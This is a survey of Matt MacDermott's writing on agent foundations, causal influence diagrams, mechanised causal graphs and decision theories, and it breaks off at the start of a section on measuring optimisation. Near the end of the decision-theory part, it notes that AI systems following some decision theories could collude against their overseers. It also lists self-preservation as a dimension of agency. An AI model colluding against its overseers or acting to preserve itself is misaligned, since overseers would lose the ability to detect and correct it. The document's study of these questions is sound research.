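# Matt MacDermott's Alignment Forum writing on causal incentives and agent foundations

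## How MacDermott divides agent foundations, and where causal incentives fit

Matt MacDermott is an AI safety researcher who has written on the Alignment Forum and its sister site LessWrong about agent foundations, a field that looks for mathematical models of agents, usually to understand or reduce risks from AI. An agent is anything that acts to achieve goals, such as a person, a squirrel or a chess program. According to Imperial College London's *Matt MacDermott* page, he was a doctoral student in computing there under Francesco Belardinelli and a member of the Causal Incentives Working Group, whose researchers use causal models to study agents and their incentives. According to Coefficient Giving's *Matt MacDermott* page, he then worked as a research scientist at LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit, and joined a philanthropic funder in January 2026 as a programme officer for technical AI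 safety.

MacDermott set out his view of the field in three pieces from 2023. On 2 February he posted *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency*, which divides the research in two. In May he posted short summaries of existing work, sorted by the same scheme. In November he published a dialogue about the field's future with the researchers Nora Ammann and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel. His other posts take up narrower questions, including how to measure optimisation.

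MacDermott gave his reasons for working on the subject in that dialogue, Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott's *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations* (2023). He argued that most accounts of how AI could go badly wrong involve agents pursuing goals people don't want them to pursue, that existing formal models of agency do little to help anyone understand or avoid those outcomes, and that developing better models seems feasible. He expected disagreement only about feasibility, and his argument for it was modest. He said that few people have spent much time trying, that agency looks like something that has a neat mathematical treatment, and that there is not much evidence yet that it lacks one.

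### AIXI and the embedded agent

MacDermott's division starts from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which attempts to list what is wrong with the usual models of agents. *Embedded Agency* uses AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a theoretically perfect learning agent, as its point of contrast. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could have generated its history so far, weights each program of length ℓ by 2^(−ℓ) so that shorter programs count for more, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. This calculation is uncomputable. AIXI also stands outside the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant compare it to Alexei, a man playing a video game, who acts on the game only through the controller and sees it only through the screen.

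Real agents are more like Emmy, the other character, who lives inside the environment she is trying to change. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She is made of the same material as everything else, so she can alter herself, and parts of her can work against the whole.

Even the idea of choosing becomes difficult for Emmy. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the $5. It then gives the $10 option a probability of zero, so calculating the expected value of taking the $10 means dividing zero by zero. An agent that decides by searching for proofs can do worse. Demski and Garrabrant show that, with enough time to search, such an agent can prove that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing, so it takes the $5. The proved statement is true only because the agent does not take the $10, since in logic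 a conditional with a false premise is true.

Demski and Garrabrant sorted these difficulties into four problems: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. They warned that the four overlap heavily.

### Normative and descriptive models

MacDermott regards most work on these four problems as normative, meaning that it concerns how an ideal agent should act. He sums up this branch as "The Hunt for Embedded AIXI". He includes decision theory, logical induction (a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them) and infra-Bayesianism (a theory of reasoning with sets of probability distributions when no single one is justified).

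Descriptive work aims to understand the agents people actually come across. MacDermott's examples include John Wentworth's sequence of posts *Basic Foundations for Agent Models*; shard theory, an informal account in which training builds up many desires that different situations activate; Andrew Critch's work on the boundaries of organisms; and *Discovering Agents*, a paper from the causal incentives group that MacDermott co-wrote.

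The two branches offer different kinds of help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The most ambitious aim of descriptive research, which MacDermott attributes to Wentworth, is to take a description that never mentions agents, such as a neural network's weights or a cell-by-cell model of a squirrel, and work out from it whether there is an agent, what its goals are and how it models the world. Engineers could then probably check whether an AI system is aligned, and perhaps edit its goals directly. Shard theorists, as he reads them, want only enough understanding to guide how goals form during training. He also expects descriptive research to help answer broad questions, such as whether intelligent things are inevitably agents and whether agents inevitably care only about outcomes.

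Normative researchers share the hope of clarifying concepts. MacDermott thinks it is reasonable to argue that ideal agency is much easier to understand than agency in practice, and that it may supply most of the insight. The normative branch also had a bolder plan to understand ideal agency well enough to build an aligned artificial general intelligence by hand, "out of toothpicks and rubber bands". The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rice and Manheim (2022) point out in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* that he was writing in 2006 about AI research in general, not safety.

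By early 2023 MacDermott thought this hope was no longer realistic, because ordinary machine learning had advanced so quickly that building a mind from first principles would take too long. He left open whether it could be done in principle. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky, Demski and Garrabrant worked, later reached a similar judgement about the research itself. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a literature review, quotes MIRI's explanation that it moved away from agent foundations because it had grown "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes".

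MacDermott then proposed a list of descriptive problems alongside the four normative ones. The normative problems are those an ambitious agent, or its creator, would face while pursuing its goals in the real world. The descriptive problems are those a researcher faces when trying to treat a physical system as an agent.

| Problem in *Embedded Agency* | What the ideal agent has to work out | MacDermott's descriptive counterpart | What the modeller has to work out |
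|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | Whether to weigh the causal, evidential or logical implications of a choice | I/O channels | What counts as an action or an observation, starting from a model without agents |
| Embedded world-models | How to model a world larger than itself | Internal components | What agents contain besides goals and world-models, and how the parts work mathematically |
| Robust delegation | How to make sure that successors share its goals | Future agents | How an agent relates to its later self or successors, and how far goals pass down |
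| Subsystem alignment | What to do if its own parts have their own agendas | Subagents and superagents | When a group of agents forms a larger agent, and how their goals relate |
| (none) | | Identifying agents | Which parts of the world contain agents, and how well the models fit them |

The pairs match only loosely. The choice between causal and evidential reasoning is mostly a normative concern, while defining an action in terms of lower-level events matters more to descriptive work. Both raise the question of where a single agent's boundaries lie.

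The fifth problem has no normative counterpart because a theorist of ideal agents can stipulate that an agent exists, while a descriptive researcher has to find it. This category also covers how accurate to expect models of agency to be (as exact as physics, or a rough guide like economics) and how close real agents come to the normative ideal. In May 2023 MacDermott renamed the problem "Agents in Practice". He added that he was trying out this framing and was not necessarily convinced that his distinctions matched real divisions in the subject.

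His summaries include a case where the normative and descriptive branches overlap. A coherence theorem is a normative result, for instance that an agent with circular preferences will repeatedly give up resources to end up where it started. Wentworth's selection theorems are meant to turn such results into predictions. If training eliminates agents that lose resources this way, the survivors should lack circular preferences. Some descriptive facts have no normative counterpart. In a separate LessWrong discussion, one commenter gave the example of modularity in evolved and trained systems, which he attributed mostly to broad optima, regions where many neighbouring designs work almost equally well. A narrow optimum is just as optimal, so principles of ideal agency give no reason to expect modules.

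### Two objections to the division

The commenter DragonGod counted himself in the descriptive school and doubted that the normative one was worth pursuing. He argued that theory built without data will largely fail to describe reality, and that safety work needs models of the systems people are dealing with. He suspected, for example, that maximising expected utility is a poor description of generally intelligent behaviour in our universe. MacDermott asked whether he expected useful general-purpose descriptive models of agency to exist. DragonGod did, and thought them more tractable than normative ones. But he preferred to speak of models of intelligent systems, because he thought foundation models (large general-purpose systems such as language models) are not well described as agents. MacDermott did not answer that point, which bears on his own case for the field because that case begins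 from the premise that the danger comes from agents.

The commenter leogao pointed to Rice and Manheim's paper, which contains a similar distinction under different names. Rice and Manheim take the distinction from Demski and elaborate it. They separate a theory good enough to build an advanced AI system whose reasoning its operators understand from a theory good enough to predict roughly what any given agent will do, including one whose workings are opaque. They put the difference in logical terms, where P(x) means that people can understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how system x will act. Building requires a theory that makes P(x) true for at least one x, while predicting requires a much stronger theory that makes it true for every x.

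MacDermott agreed that the two distinctions line up but rejected the ranking. He answered that the two tasks call for different kinds of understanding, especially if the agent to be built is a theoretical ideal. Building a perfect chess algorithm differs from summarising how an arbitrary algorithm plays, and someone could attempt the summary without knowing the rules.

The chess example is persuasive that the two tasks need different kinds of knowledge. The quantifier argument works only if one predicate covers both tasks, and a summary of someone's play doesn't explain how to play perfectly. But the example doesn't show that descriptive work is easy. MacDermott says Wentworth aims to read goals out of any system's weights, which comes close to the demand that Rice and Manheim describe. Shard theorists hope to guide how goals form in one training process, which requires far less.

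### Causal graphs and influence diagrams

MacDermott's own research group works with causal graphs. A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. It also includes a rule for each variable that determines its value, or the probabilities of its values, from the variables that point to it. Hammond, Everitt and colleagues introduce the idea to forum readers in *Causality* with the example of a garden sprinkler. The sprinkler is on 30% of the time. The grass is certain to turn green if the sprinkler is on and has a 30% chance if it is off.

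Overall, the grass turns green 51% of the time. Someone who sees green grass should raise their estimate that the sprinkler was on from 30% to about 59%, but someone who paints the grass green should leave it at 30%. Painting the grass is an intervention, which replaces the rule for one variable and leaves the other rules alone. The probabilities of the different combinations of sprinkler and grass are not enough to predict an intervention's effect, because they are compatible with a causal arrow in either direction.

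*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the formal version. Each variable has a function that computes its value from its parents in the graph and a private source of randomness. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x. A soft intervention replaces that function with a different one, so X still responds to its parents but in a new way.

A causal influence diagram adds an agent to a causal graph by sorting the variables into chance, decision and utility nodes and leaving the rule for each decision blank. In the garden, rain is a chance node, Mr Jones's choice about the sprinkler is a decision, and the greenness of the grass is his utility. An arrow from rain to sprinkler means that he knows the weather when he chooses. A policy fills in the blank rules, which turns the diagram back into an ordinary causal graph. An optimal policy maximizes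 the expected total of the utility nodes. If the grass turns green whenever it rains or the sprinkler is on, Mr Jones should turn the sprinkler on in dry weather, and what he does in the rain makes no difference.

### Why MacDermott counts causal incentives as descriptive

Influence diagrams began as a tool for helping people make better decisions. Everitt and colleagues instead used them to predict what a machine learning system will do if training leads it to optimise some objective. A footnote in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) links the diagrams to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a system from its mechanics (the physical stance) and predicting it from its goals (the intentional stance). A plain causal graph can represent the physical stance, and an influence diagram can represent the intentional stance.

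MacDermott classes the programme as descriptive because it concerns how one should expect agents to behave. Work on incentives addresses this question for particular situations, and *Discovering Agents* addresses it at the most abstract level by proposing a behavioural definition of agency. He files the whole programme under "Agents in Practice".

He also says it assumes that researchers learn most by looking outside an agent, at its training data, the way its rewards are calculated and the situations it meets. On this view, if an internal feature of the agent matters, they can probably derive it from those facts.

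In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a university wants to predict applicants' grades. In the diagram, race affects which high school a student attended, and the school affects the student's education and so the grade. If an optimal predictor is given the high school, its output may depend on race, even though race is not among its inputs. Withholding the high school prevents this. Gender has no effect on grades in this example, so an optimal predictor does not need it. These conclusions can be reached without examining the predictor's internals, but they depend on the predictor being optimal or nearly so. The programme therefore describes real systems using an idealised model, and DragonGod's doubt about expected utility applies to it too.

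Jon Richens and Tom Everitt proved in a 2024 paper, listed by the Causal Incentives Working Group, that an agent which keeps performing well when its circumstances shift must have learned a causal model of the world. MacDermott had noted in May 2023 that some of the group's work was moving towards this kind of inference, from an agent's behaviour to its internal structure, and he likened the approach to Wentworth's selection theorems.

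Wentworth also uses causal models, but he starts with a detailed, low-level model of the world and tries to derive actions, observations and utilities from it. He suggests, for example, defining actions and observations as information that survives well over a distance. He hopes to prove that any system which reliably steers far-off parts of the world into a small range of states is very likely searching over an internal model of the world. As of May 2023, MacDermott believed this work was still going on. The causal incentives researchers skip the derivation and start with high-level variables such as "sprinkler" or "high school".

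A reader objected to that shortcut in the comments on *Causality*. He argued that something has to decide how to divide the world into variables, and that an AI might divide it differently from a person. In his example, a sprinkler should run only when a violet cube is on the lawn. The owner puts down a cube painted in a fine mix of red and blue, which looks violet to him, but the sensor doesn't register it as violet and the grass dies. A member of the group accepted that causality is relative to a choice of variables. He replied that once people agree on how to measure and set each variable, the causal relations among them are objective, and that natural language has the same difficulty. This is a fair defence of causal graphs as a language for describing AI systems, but it leaves MacDermott's first descriptive problem, where actions and observations come from, to people like Wentworth.

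### The 2023 dialogue and the field since then

In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, the three participants agreed to assume the research was valuable and discuss how to strengthen the field. MacDermott's main question was whether the field should stay idiosyncratic or become more like an ordinary academic discipline. He wanted many people with varied expertise to think about agency, hoping that a small fraction would find something fundamental.

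When asked what he would do with two capable staff and $500,000, MacDermott proposed "Reverse MATS". MATS is a programme in which senior alignment researchers mentor newcomers, and his February post came out of it. In his reversed version, a junior person who knows the alignment literature would join an established scientist in a field such as complexity science or information theory, and the two would look for a connection between that field and alignment. The junior person would catch mistakes that alignment researchers already know about, such as assuming that a trained model's goal must match its training signal. MacDermott admitted that it would be hard to approach scientists cold, since he knew of no good introduction that made a common-sense case to academics for basic research on agency. He also wondered whether "alignment theory" would be a better name for the work, since it would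 leave newcomers free to decide whether to focus on agency.

Ammann doubted that juniors should be the main focus. She put more weight on workshops and networks, and wanted close contact with applied work such as interpretability. Gietelink Oldenziel thought that ideas persuade academics better than money does, and that each academic needs to see a problem they could tackle with their particular methods.

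The commenters disagreed about what the conversation should have covered. aysja argued for open-ended study of agency, while Thomas Kwa complained that the participants had skipped the technical problems. The participants had deliberately left out the question of the field's value, but Kwa's complaint is still partly fair. MacDermott based his claim that better models are within reach on how little anyone had tried, and only technical progress could confirm it.

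Three statements on the mattmacdermott user page were options he added to *Poll For Topics of Discussion and Disagreement*, a thread that invited users to post positions for others to vote on, so they are not necessarily his own answer to his question. The first is that agent foundations should become more academic on the margin, with more papers per blog post. The other two endorse empirical agent foundations and rate communities such as artificial life and active inference as at least as relevant to alignment as LessWrong's own research.

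A defender of the field wrote in the 2025 post *Agent foundations* that agency does not depend on what an agent is made of, so researchers need not experiment directly on the physical world, though they are still unsure which mathematical objects are the right ones to study. A critic on LessWrong answered that the field had persistently failed to connect its idealised models to real systems, and asked for testable predictions. One researcher replied that he had predicted language models would approximate Solomonoff induction, the prediction method built into AIXI, reasonably well without extra training, and that they apparently do. He called the link between this prediction and agent foundations very loose.

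MacDermott had dismissed the hand-built AI because machine learning was moving too fast. The 2025 post *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that partial progress on agent foundations is still worth making now, because AI systems may soon be able to carry on a line of research, and people will be better able to direct them if they already understand it. A commenter replied that short timelines probably cut the value of such work by a factor of ten, because the same hours could go to the safety of existing systems or to policy.

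Some new money has gone towards the theoretical side. By August 2026, Resolution, a new organisation formerly called Sequent, was recruiting for agent foundations research. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo credits it with taking seriously the idea that deep, principled theories of intelligence can be discovered. Resolution also plans to automate alignment research, which Ngo worries will speed up AI capabilities because building an automated alignment researcher is so similar to building an automated capabilities researcher.

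## Mechanised causal graphs as an account of agency and of decision theories

Anyone who draws a causal influence diagram has to say which variable is the agent's decision and which is its utility. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, posted on 30 June 2023, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues tried to explain what makes those labels correct. They use "agency" to mean goal-directedness, or acting as if trying to steer the world in some direction. They argue that a goal-directed agent behaves as it does because of the consequences. For example, Mr Jones turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green, and he probably wouldn't bother if the grass didn't need water.

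### Why Mr Jones changes his watering policy

In the simplest graph of Mr Jones's garden, the arrow from the sprinkler to the grass represents his influence but not his reasons, and the arrow would be the same if the sprinkler were on a timer.

To include the reasons, MacDermott and colleagues add a mechanism node for each variable. This node represents the rule that sets the variable's value, given the variables that point to it. The sprinkler's mechanism is Mr Jones's watering policy, and the grass's mechanism is how it responds to water. Each mechanism has an arrow to its variable, which is called an object-level node. MacDermott and colleagues then add an arrow from the grass mechanism to the watering policy.

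Suppose someone intervenes on the grass mechanism by replacing the lawn with a type of grass that needs less water. Mr Jones can now keep his lawn green with less watering, so he changes his policy. The authors call this response adaptation and treat it as the most important feature of a goal-directed agent.

Now suppose someone paints the grass green one afternoon. This sets the colour of the grass but doesn't change its mechanism. The watering policy stays the same because no arrow runs to it from the object-level grass node. By definition, an object-level intervention comes too late for Mr Jones to take it into account when he chooses a policy. If a neighbour painted the lawn every day and Mr Jones knew it, he might well stop watering, but a modeller would have to represent that painting as a change to the grass mechanism. The same physical act can be either kind of intervention, depending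 on whether the agent has a chance to adjust to it.

### The dimensions of agency

Adaptation and other features of agents come in degrees. MacDermott and colleagues list eight dimensions, four of them aspects of adaptation, and connect them to the strength or quality of causal relationships.

| Dimension | Causal relationship it concerns |
|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom | The range of values the decision variable can take |
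| Influence | The effect of the decision on variables downstream, such as the grass |
| Speed of adaptation | How quickly the policy responds when another mechanism changes |
| Effectiveness of adaptation | How well the agent performs with a given change, compared with how it performs without it |
| Robustness | Which changes to the environment's mechanisms the policy responds to appropriately |
| Retargetability | Which changes to the utility's mechanism the policy responds to |
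| Coherence | Whether the agent's different decisions respond to the same mechanisms, and so serve similar goals |
| Self-preservation | Whether the agent acts to keep itself, and so its pursuit of its goal, in existence |

They add two more possibilities. One is how well a barrier, such as a cell wall or the encryption of a company's internal emails, separates the agent from its environment. The other is how much information the agent has about its environment.

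A system can rank high on one dimension and low on another. The Go program AlphaGo is more coherent than a person but has far fewer options. Self-preservation fits the scheme least well because it has no obvious arrow of its own in the sprinkler graph. According to a footnote, a preference about one's own agency would probably need another layer of nodes, with mechanisms for the mechanisms. The post leaves open whether the dimensions are independent and whether they can be combined into one measure of goal-directedness, a problem MacDermott took up in later work.

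### A test for decisions and utilities

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) had already made adaptation a formal test of agency. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

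The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but because the floor is icy, it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, these numbers reverse, and a mouse that knows about the change chooses left. Making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way also reverses its choice.

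The mouse's policy therefore responds to both the rule for the cheese and the rule for the ice. But the mouse wants the cheese, and its position matters only as a way of getting it. To separate the goal from the means, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position and lets the mouse know. The mouse then stops responding to the rule for the ice. It still responds to the rule for the cheese as long as its choice can affect the outcome, and stops if its choice has no effect on anything. Kenton and colleagues call the arrow from the cheese mechanism to the policy a terminal edge.

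The full procedure has two stages:

1. The experimenter holds every variable fixed except two, changes one of them and sees whether the other responds. If it does, an arrow goes in. Doing this for every pair, mechanisms included, gives the mechanised graph. Further experiments that cut variables off from their effects show which arrows between mechanisms are terminal.
2. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge runs into its mechanism and a utility if a terminal edge runs out of its mechanism. Decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect belong to the same agent.

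Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the correct diagram under strong assumptions. Agents must maximise expected utility in every situation, however the experimenter changes the mechanisms, and must break ties the same way every time. The experimenter must be able to give any variable any deterministic rule. Different agents must have separate groups of decisions and utilities. Finally, only decisions may have terminal edges running into their mechanisms. This last assumption nearly presupposes the conclusion, because it rules out mistaking something else for a decision. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the real decisions but may also label other variables as decisions.

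The requirement for separate groups excludes some cases that matter for AI safety. In an assistance game, a robot helps a person whose preferences it has to infer, and the two share one utility, so the procedure labels them as a single agent. The procedure can also miss an agent if that agent's decision has no direct path to its utility.

Even so, the test exposed a gap in the group's earlier work. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues proposed a recommender system that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user, and concluded that it would have no incentive to control how the user's opinions change. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the predictions come from. If developers trained the model on past users' clicks, a change in how recommendations shift people's opinions would change the predicted clicks, and so the recommender's policy. By the adaptation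 test, the recommender would then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way. The original diagram fits both versions of the system, and only the mechanised graph distinguishes them. Kenton and colleagues conclude that incentive analysis using ordinary influence diagrams is reliable only when no mechanism other than a policy depends on another mechanism.

### What counts as a mechanism

Roman Leventov argued in the LessWrong comments on *Discovering Agents* that there is no clear boundary between mechanisms and object-level variables. As he saw it, object-level variables are just the ones the modeller put in the object-level graph. He thought the recommender's model of the user was a mechanism for the user's original opinions, although the paper treats it as an object-level variable.

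Another commenter said that applying the test to a physical system requires first deciding what counts as a policy. Does a spinal reflex count? When an ant joins a fight, is it acting on some inner representation of wanting its queen to survive? The commenter doubted that such questions have objectively right answers, and thought the definition mostly showed how hard it is to identify agents.

One of the paper's authors agreed that the formalism relies on a division of the variables, but pointed to an appendix that derives one from a repeated game. In each of two rounds, a learner chooses one of several slot-machine arms and receives a reward. Its policy in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first, so the rule for rewards indirectly influences the later policy. Removing the first round's choice and reward from the graph turns that influence into a direct arrow. Merging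 the corresponding rules from the two rounds then gives the mechanised graph. In effect, the division separates what stays fixed during a round (the mechanisms) from what happens in it (the object-level variables).

The author also answered that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so its agency comes from evolution, much as a thermostat's comes from its designers. He hoped to work out a notion of "proper agents", such as people, who can adapt without evolving again.

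The repeated game is a good answer when an agent learns only between rounds. Leventov had objected to that assumption, since people can change a policy in response to a single event, and others can anticipate the change. The same problem arises for language models. According to Kenton and colleagues, the process of training a policy by reinforcement learning is an agent, but the resulting policy generally is not, because it no longer changes. But MacDermott and colleagues place language models at the highest of Dennett's levels of adaptation, partly because people can teach them things in a prompt.

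These verdicts are compatible if they concern different policies. A deployed language model doesn't adapt if its policy is the whole fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, but it can if its policy is the way it acts after reading its prompt. One reader imagined a language-model agent in a simulated world where someone lowers the force of gravity. The agent notices and changes how it moves, though its weights stay the same. It would be odd to call this system a non-agent, but the formalism allows it if the modeller divides the variables in certain ways.

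MacDermott and his co-authors already accept that agency depends on the choice of variables. A footnote in *Agency from a causal perspective* says that if Mr Jones's sprinkler broke, he would have no agency relative to the "frame" of the sprinkler graph, though he could still walk around his garden. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer whose blueprint determines how it turns out, which in turn determines whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the graph leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if it leaves out correctness.

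This admission doesn't quite answer Leventov's objection, because choosing which variables to include is different from choosing which of them are mechanisms. The authors could consistently treat both choices as part of the frame, but then the question "is this system an agent?" would have no answer until someone had made both. For safety, it would help to know whether reasonable choices usually give the same answer. An author said in the comments that he expected a model with agents to still have at least one after modellers merge variables into coarser ones, even if the number of agents changes, but he had no results to show this. According to *a phylogeny of agents*, researchers at Google DeepMind have since argued for the more general view that agency is frame-dependent.

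In the same discussion, the author said that the work's main value was conceptual, and that whether the experiments were possible in principle mattered more than whether anyone could run them. This defence is reasonable, and the recommender example supports it. But the defence is more modest than the paper's description of an algorithm for "discovering agents from empirical data".

### Three decision theories in one graph

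In July 2023 MacDermott used the same graphs to compare theories of how an agent should choose. In his scheme, this applies a tool from descriptive research to a normative question. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) covers three main theories, which all maximise expected utility but calculate it differently. In the formulas below, U is utility, D is the decision, Π is the policy and O is what the agent has observed.

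- Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the action that would be the best news. It conditions on the decision, calculating E[U | D = d, O = o].
- Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action with the best causal effect. It intervenes on the decision, calculating E[U | do(D = d), O = o].
- Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends choosing as if for every instance of one's decision procedure. It intervenes on the policy and ignores what the agent has observed, calculating E[U | do(Π = π)]. It also uses a graph whose arrows include logical dependence, such as the dependence of two copies of a program on what that program outputs.

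This definition of FDT is MacDermott and colleagues' own proposal. It has the agent choose a whole policy, whereas earlier presentations had the agent choose what its decision procedure outputs for the current observation.

Newcomb's problem separates CDT from the other two. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing). A predictor that is right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted one-boxing.

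In the mechanised graph, the agent's policy has arrows to its decision and to the predictor's mechanism, and the predictor's mechanism has an arrow to the prediction. The prediction and the decision both affect the payoff. The predictor's mechanism responds to the agent's policy here, whereas in the garden example Mr Jones's policy responded to the grass mechanism.

The table gives the expected payoffs, where m is the probability that the opaque box is full.

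| Theory | Operation | One-boxing | Two-boxing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on the decision | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |
| CDT | Intervene on the decision | $1,000,000 × m | $1,000,000 × m + $1,000 | Both boxes |
| FDT | Intervene on the policy | $990,000 | $11,000 | One box |

EDT treats the decision as evidence about the policy, and so about the prediction. The chance that the million is there is 99% if the agent one-boxes and 1% if it two-boxes. CDT's intervention cuts the arrow from policy to decision, so the decision carries no information about the prediction, and m is the same for both options. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever m is. FDT gives the same probabilities as EDT, but it does so by setting the policy, which changes both the decision and the prediction downstream of it.

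### Updatelessness and the taxonomy

EDT and FDT come apart when both boxes are transparent. In this version, the predictor fills the second box if and only if it predicts that the agent will one-box on seeing the million. An agent following EDT has seen the million and conditions on that fact, so it is comparing $1,000,000 with $1,001,000, and it takes both boxes. CDT gives the same advice. (One sentence of the paper has CDT one-boxing here, but this is a slip, since its summary table and its reasoning both give two-boxing.)

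Because they reason this way, EDT and CDT agents will rarely see the million. They get $1,000 in 99% of cases and $1,001,000 in the rest, an average of $11,000. An agent that could commit in advance to leaving the $1,000 whenever it saw the million would average $990,010. FDT acts as though it had made that commitment. MacDermott and colleagues call this feature updatelessness, and the graph shows that it requires the agent both to choose a policy instead of a single action and to stop conditioning on what it sees.

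Logical dependence matters in their third example, in which two agents with identical source code play a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. On a physical reading of the graph, the shared code is a common cause of the two policies, and intervening on one agent's policy doesn't change the other's. On a logical reading, intervening on one agent's policy changes what the code does wherever it runs, so an arrow goes from that policy to the other agent's.

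Combining the three ways of calculating with the choice between updateful and updateless reasoning gives six theories.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
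| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The scheme simplifies an earlier one by Scott Garrabrant, which also distinguished agents that see themselves as physical objects from agents that see themselves as algorithms. MacDermott and colleagues think this distinction makes no difference to an evidential theory, because evidence about what one agent does is also evidence about what similar agents do.

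### How much the graphs settle

The graphs clear up at least one old confusion about transparent Newcomb. In some versions of the problem, the predictor forecasts the decision itself. An agent that one-boxes only when the million is missing would then falsify every forecast, contradicting the claim that the predictor is reliable. In a graph, the prediction and the decision would affect each other, forming a loop. MacDermott and colleagues remove the loop by requiring that predictions depend on the agent's policy. The predictor then forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a full box, and the agent can't falsify that forecast by how it responds to an empty one.

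But the graphs don't determine which decision theory an agent should follow. Two people can agree on every arrow in Newcomb's problem and still disagree about whether to condition or intervene, and on which node. The paper's case for FDT comes from the payoffs and the advantages of precommitment, which philosophers had already debated without mechanised graphs.

FDT faces a further problem, which the paper acknowledges. Nobody has a procedure that an agent could use to learn about logical dependence. By contrast, an agent can estimate what EDT needs by watching similar agents make the same choice. For CDT, it could in principle run a randomised trial that assigns actions to similar agents, provided the predictor can't foresee the assignments. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the modeller draws the arrow between the two policies because the problem states that the agents share their code. A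 mechanised graph can represent this dependence, but it doesn't give an agent a way to discover it. MacDermott had made the same complaint about attempts to formalise logical dependence, including FDT and proof-based decision theory, in *Some Summaries of Agent Foundations Work* (2023), posted two months earlier. He wrote that none of them did much to explain how an agent in the real world could learn which variables depend logically on its decision.

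MacDermott and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by using updateless EDT, which requires no knowledge of logical causation and matches FDT in all three examples. They think the two theories differ only in cases that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion, where a common cause produces both a tendency to smoke and cancer. If they are right, updateless EDT can probably replace FDT in practice. The suggestion is useful, though an agent would still have to decide which other agents are similar enough to learn from.

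In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticises an earlier proposal to define CDT using interventions in causal graphs. An intervention makes a variable independent of its usual causes, and he argues that an ordinary choice need not do this. For example, an agent's disposition might fully determine whether it one-boxes, and the predictor might err only because it has imperfect evidence about that disposition. The agent still has to choose, but nothing in the situation corresponds to an intervention on its choice. This objection matters less for MacDermott and colleagues, who treat an intervention as something an outsider could do.

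Another of Schwarz's objections concerns agents who are unsure which causal model is correct. Suppose an agent gives equal credence to two hypotheses. An intervention and a good outcome each have a 90% chance of occurring under the first hypothesis and a 10% chance under the second, and the two events are independent under both. Learning that the intervention occurred makes the first hypothesis more likely, which raises the probability of the good outcome from 50% to 82%. An agent that chose the intervention for this reason would be acting on a correlation, even though the intervention has no effect on the outcome.

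Schwarz's solution is to calculate expected utility separately under each causal hypothesis, then average the results using the agent's existing credences. In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses are that the box is full and that it is empty. Two-boxing gains $1,000 more than one-boxing under either hypothesis, so CDT still recommends two-boxing, without any interventions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the issue because their examples give the agent a single known model, but a real agent would rarely have one.

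The paper also has a descriptive purpose that doesn't depend on deciding which theory is right. Some AI safety proposals have several AI systems police one another, in the hope that they won't collude against their overseers. MacDermott and colleagues warn that some decision theories would let such systems collude. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, for instance, copies of an agent cooperate if they follow EDT or FDT and defect if they follow CDT. Someone who knew which theory a system approximately followed could use the graph to predict its choice, but identifying that theory would take experiments on the system itself.

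## Whether optimisation and goal-directedness can be measured

MacDermott did not quantify any of his eight dimensions of agency. In May 2023, seven weeks before he published that list, he and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had started trying to measure a narrower concept in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. They wanted to know whether optimisation, the process of pushing outcomes towards what someone prefers, could be quantified as information had been. Their model was Claude Shannon's information theory, which turned a vague idea into a quantity, measured in bits, that means the same thing in every setting.

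### Counting optimisation in bits

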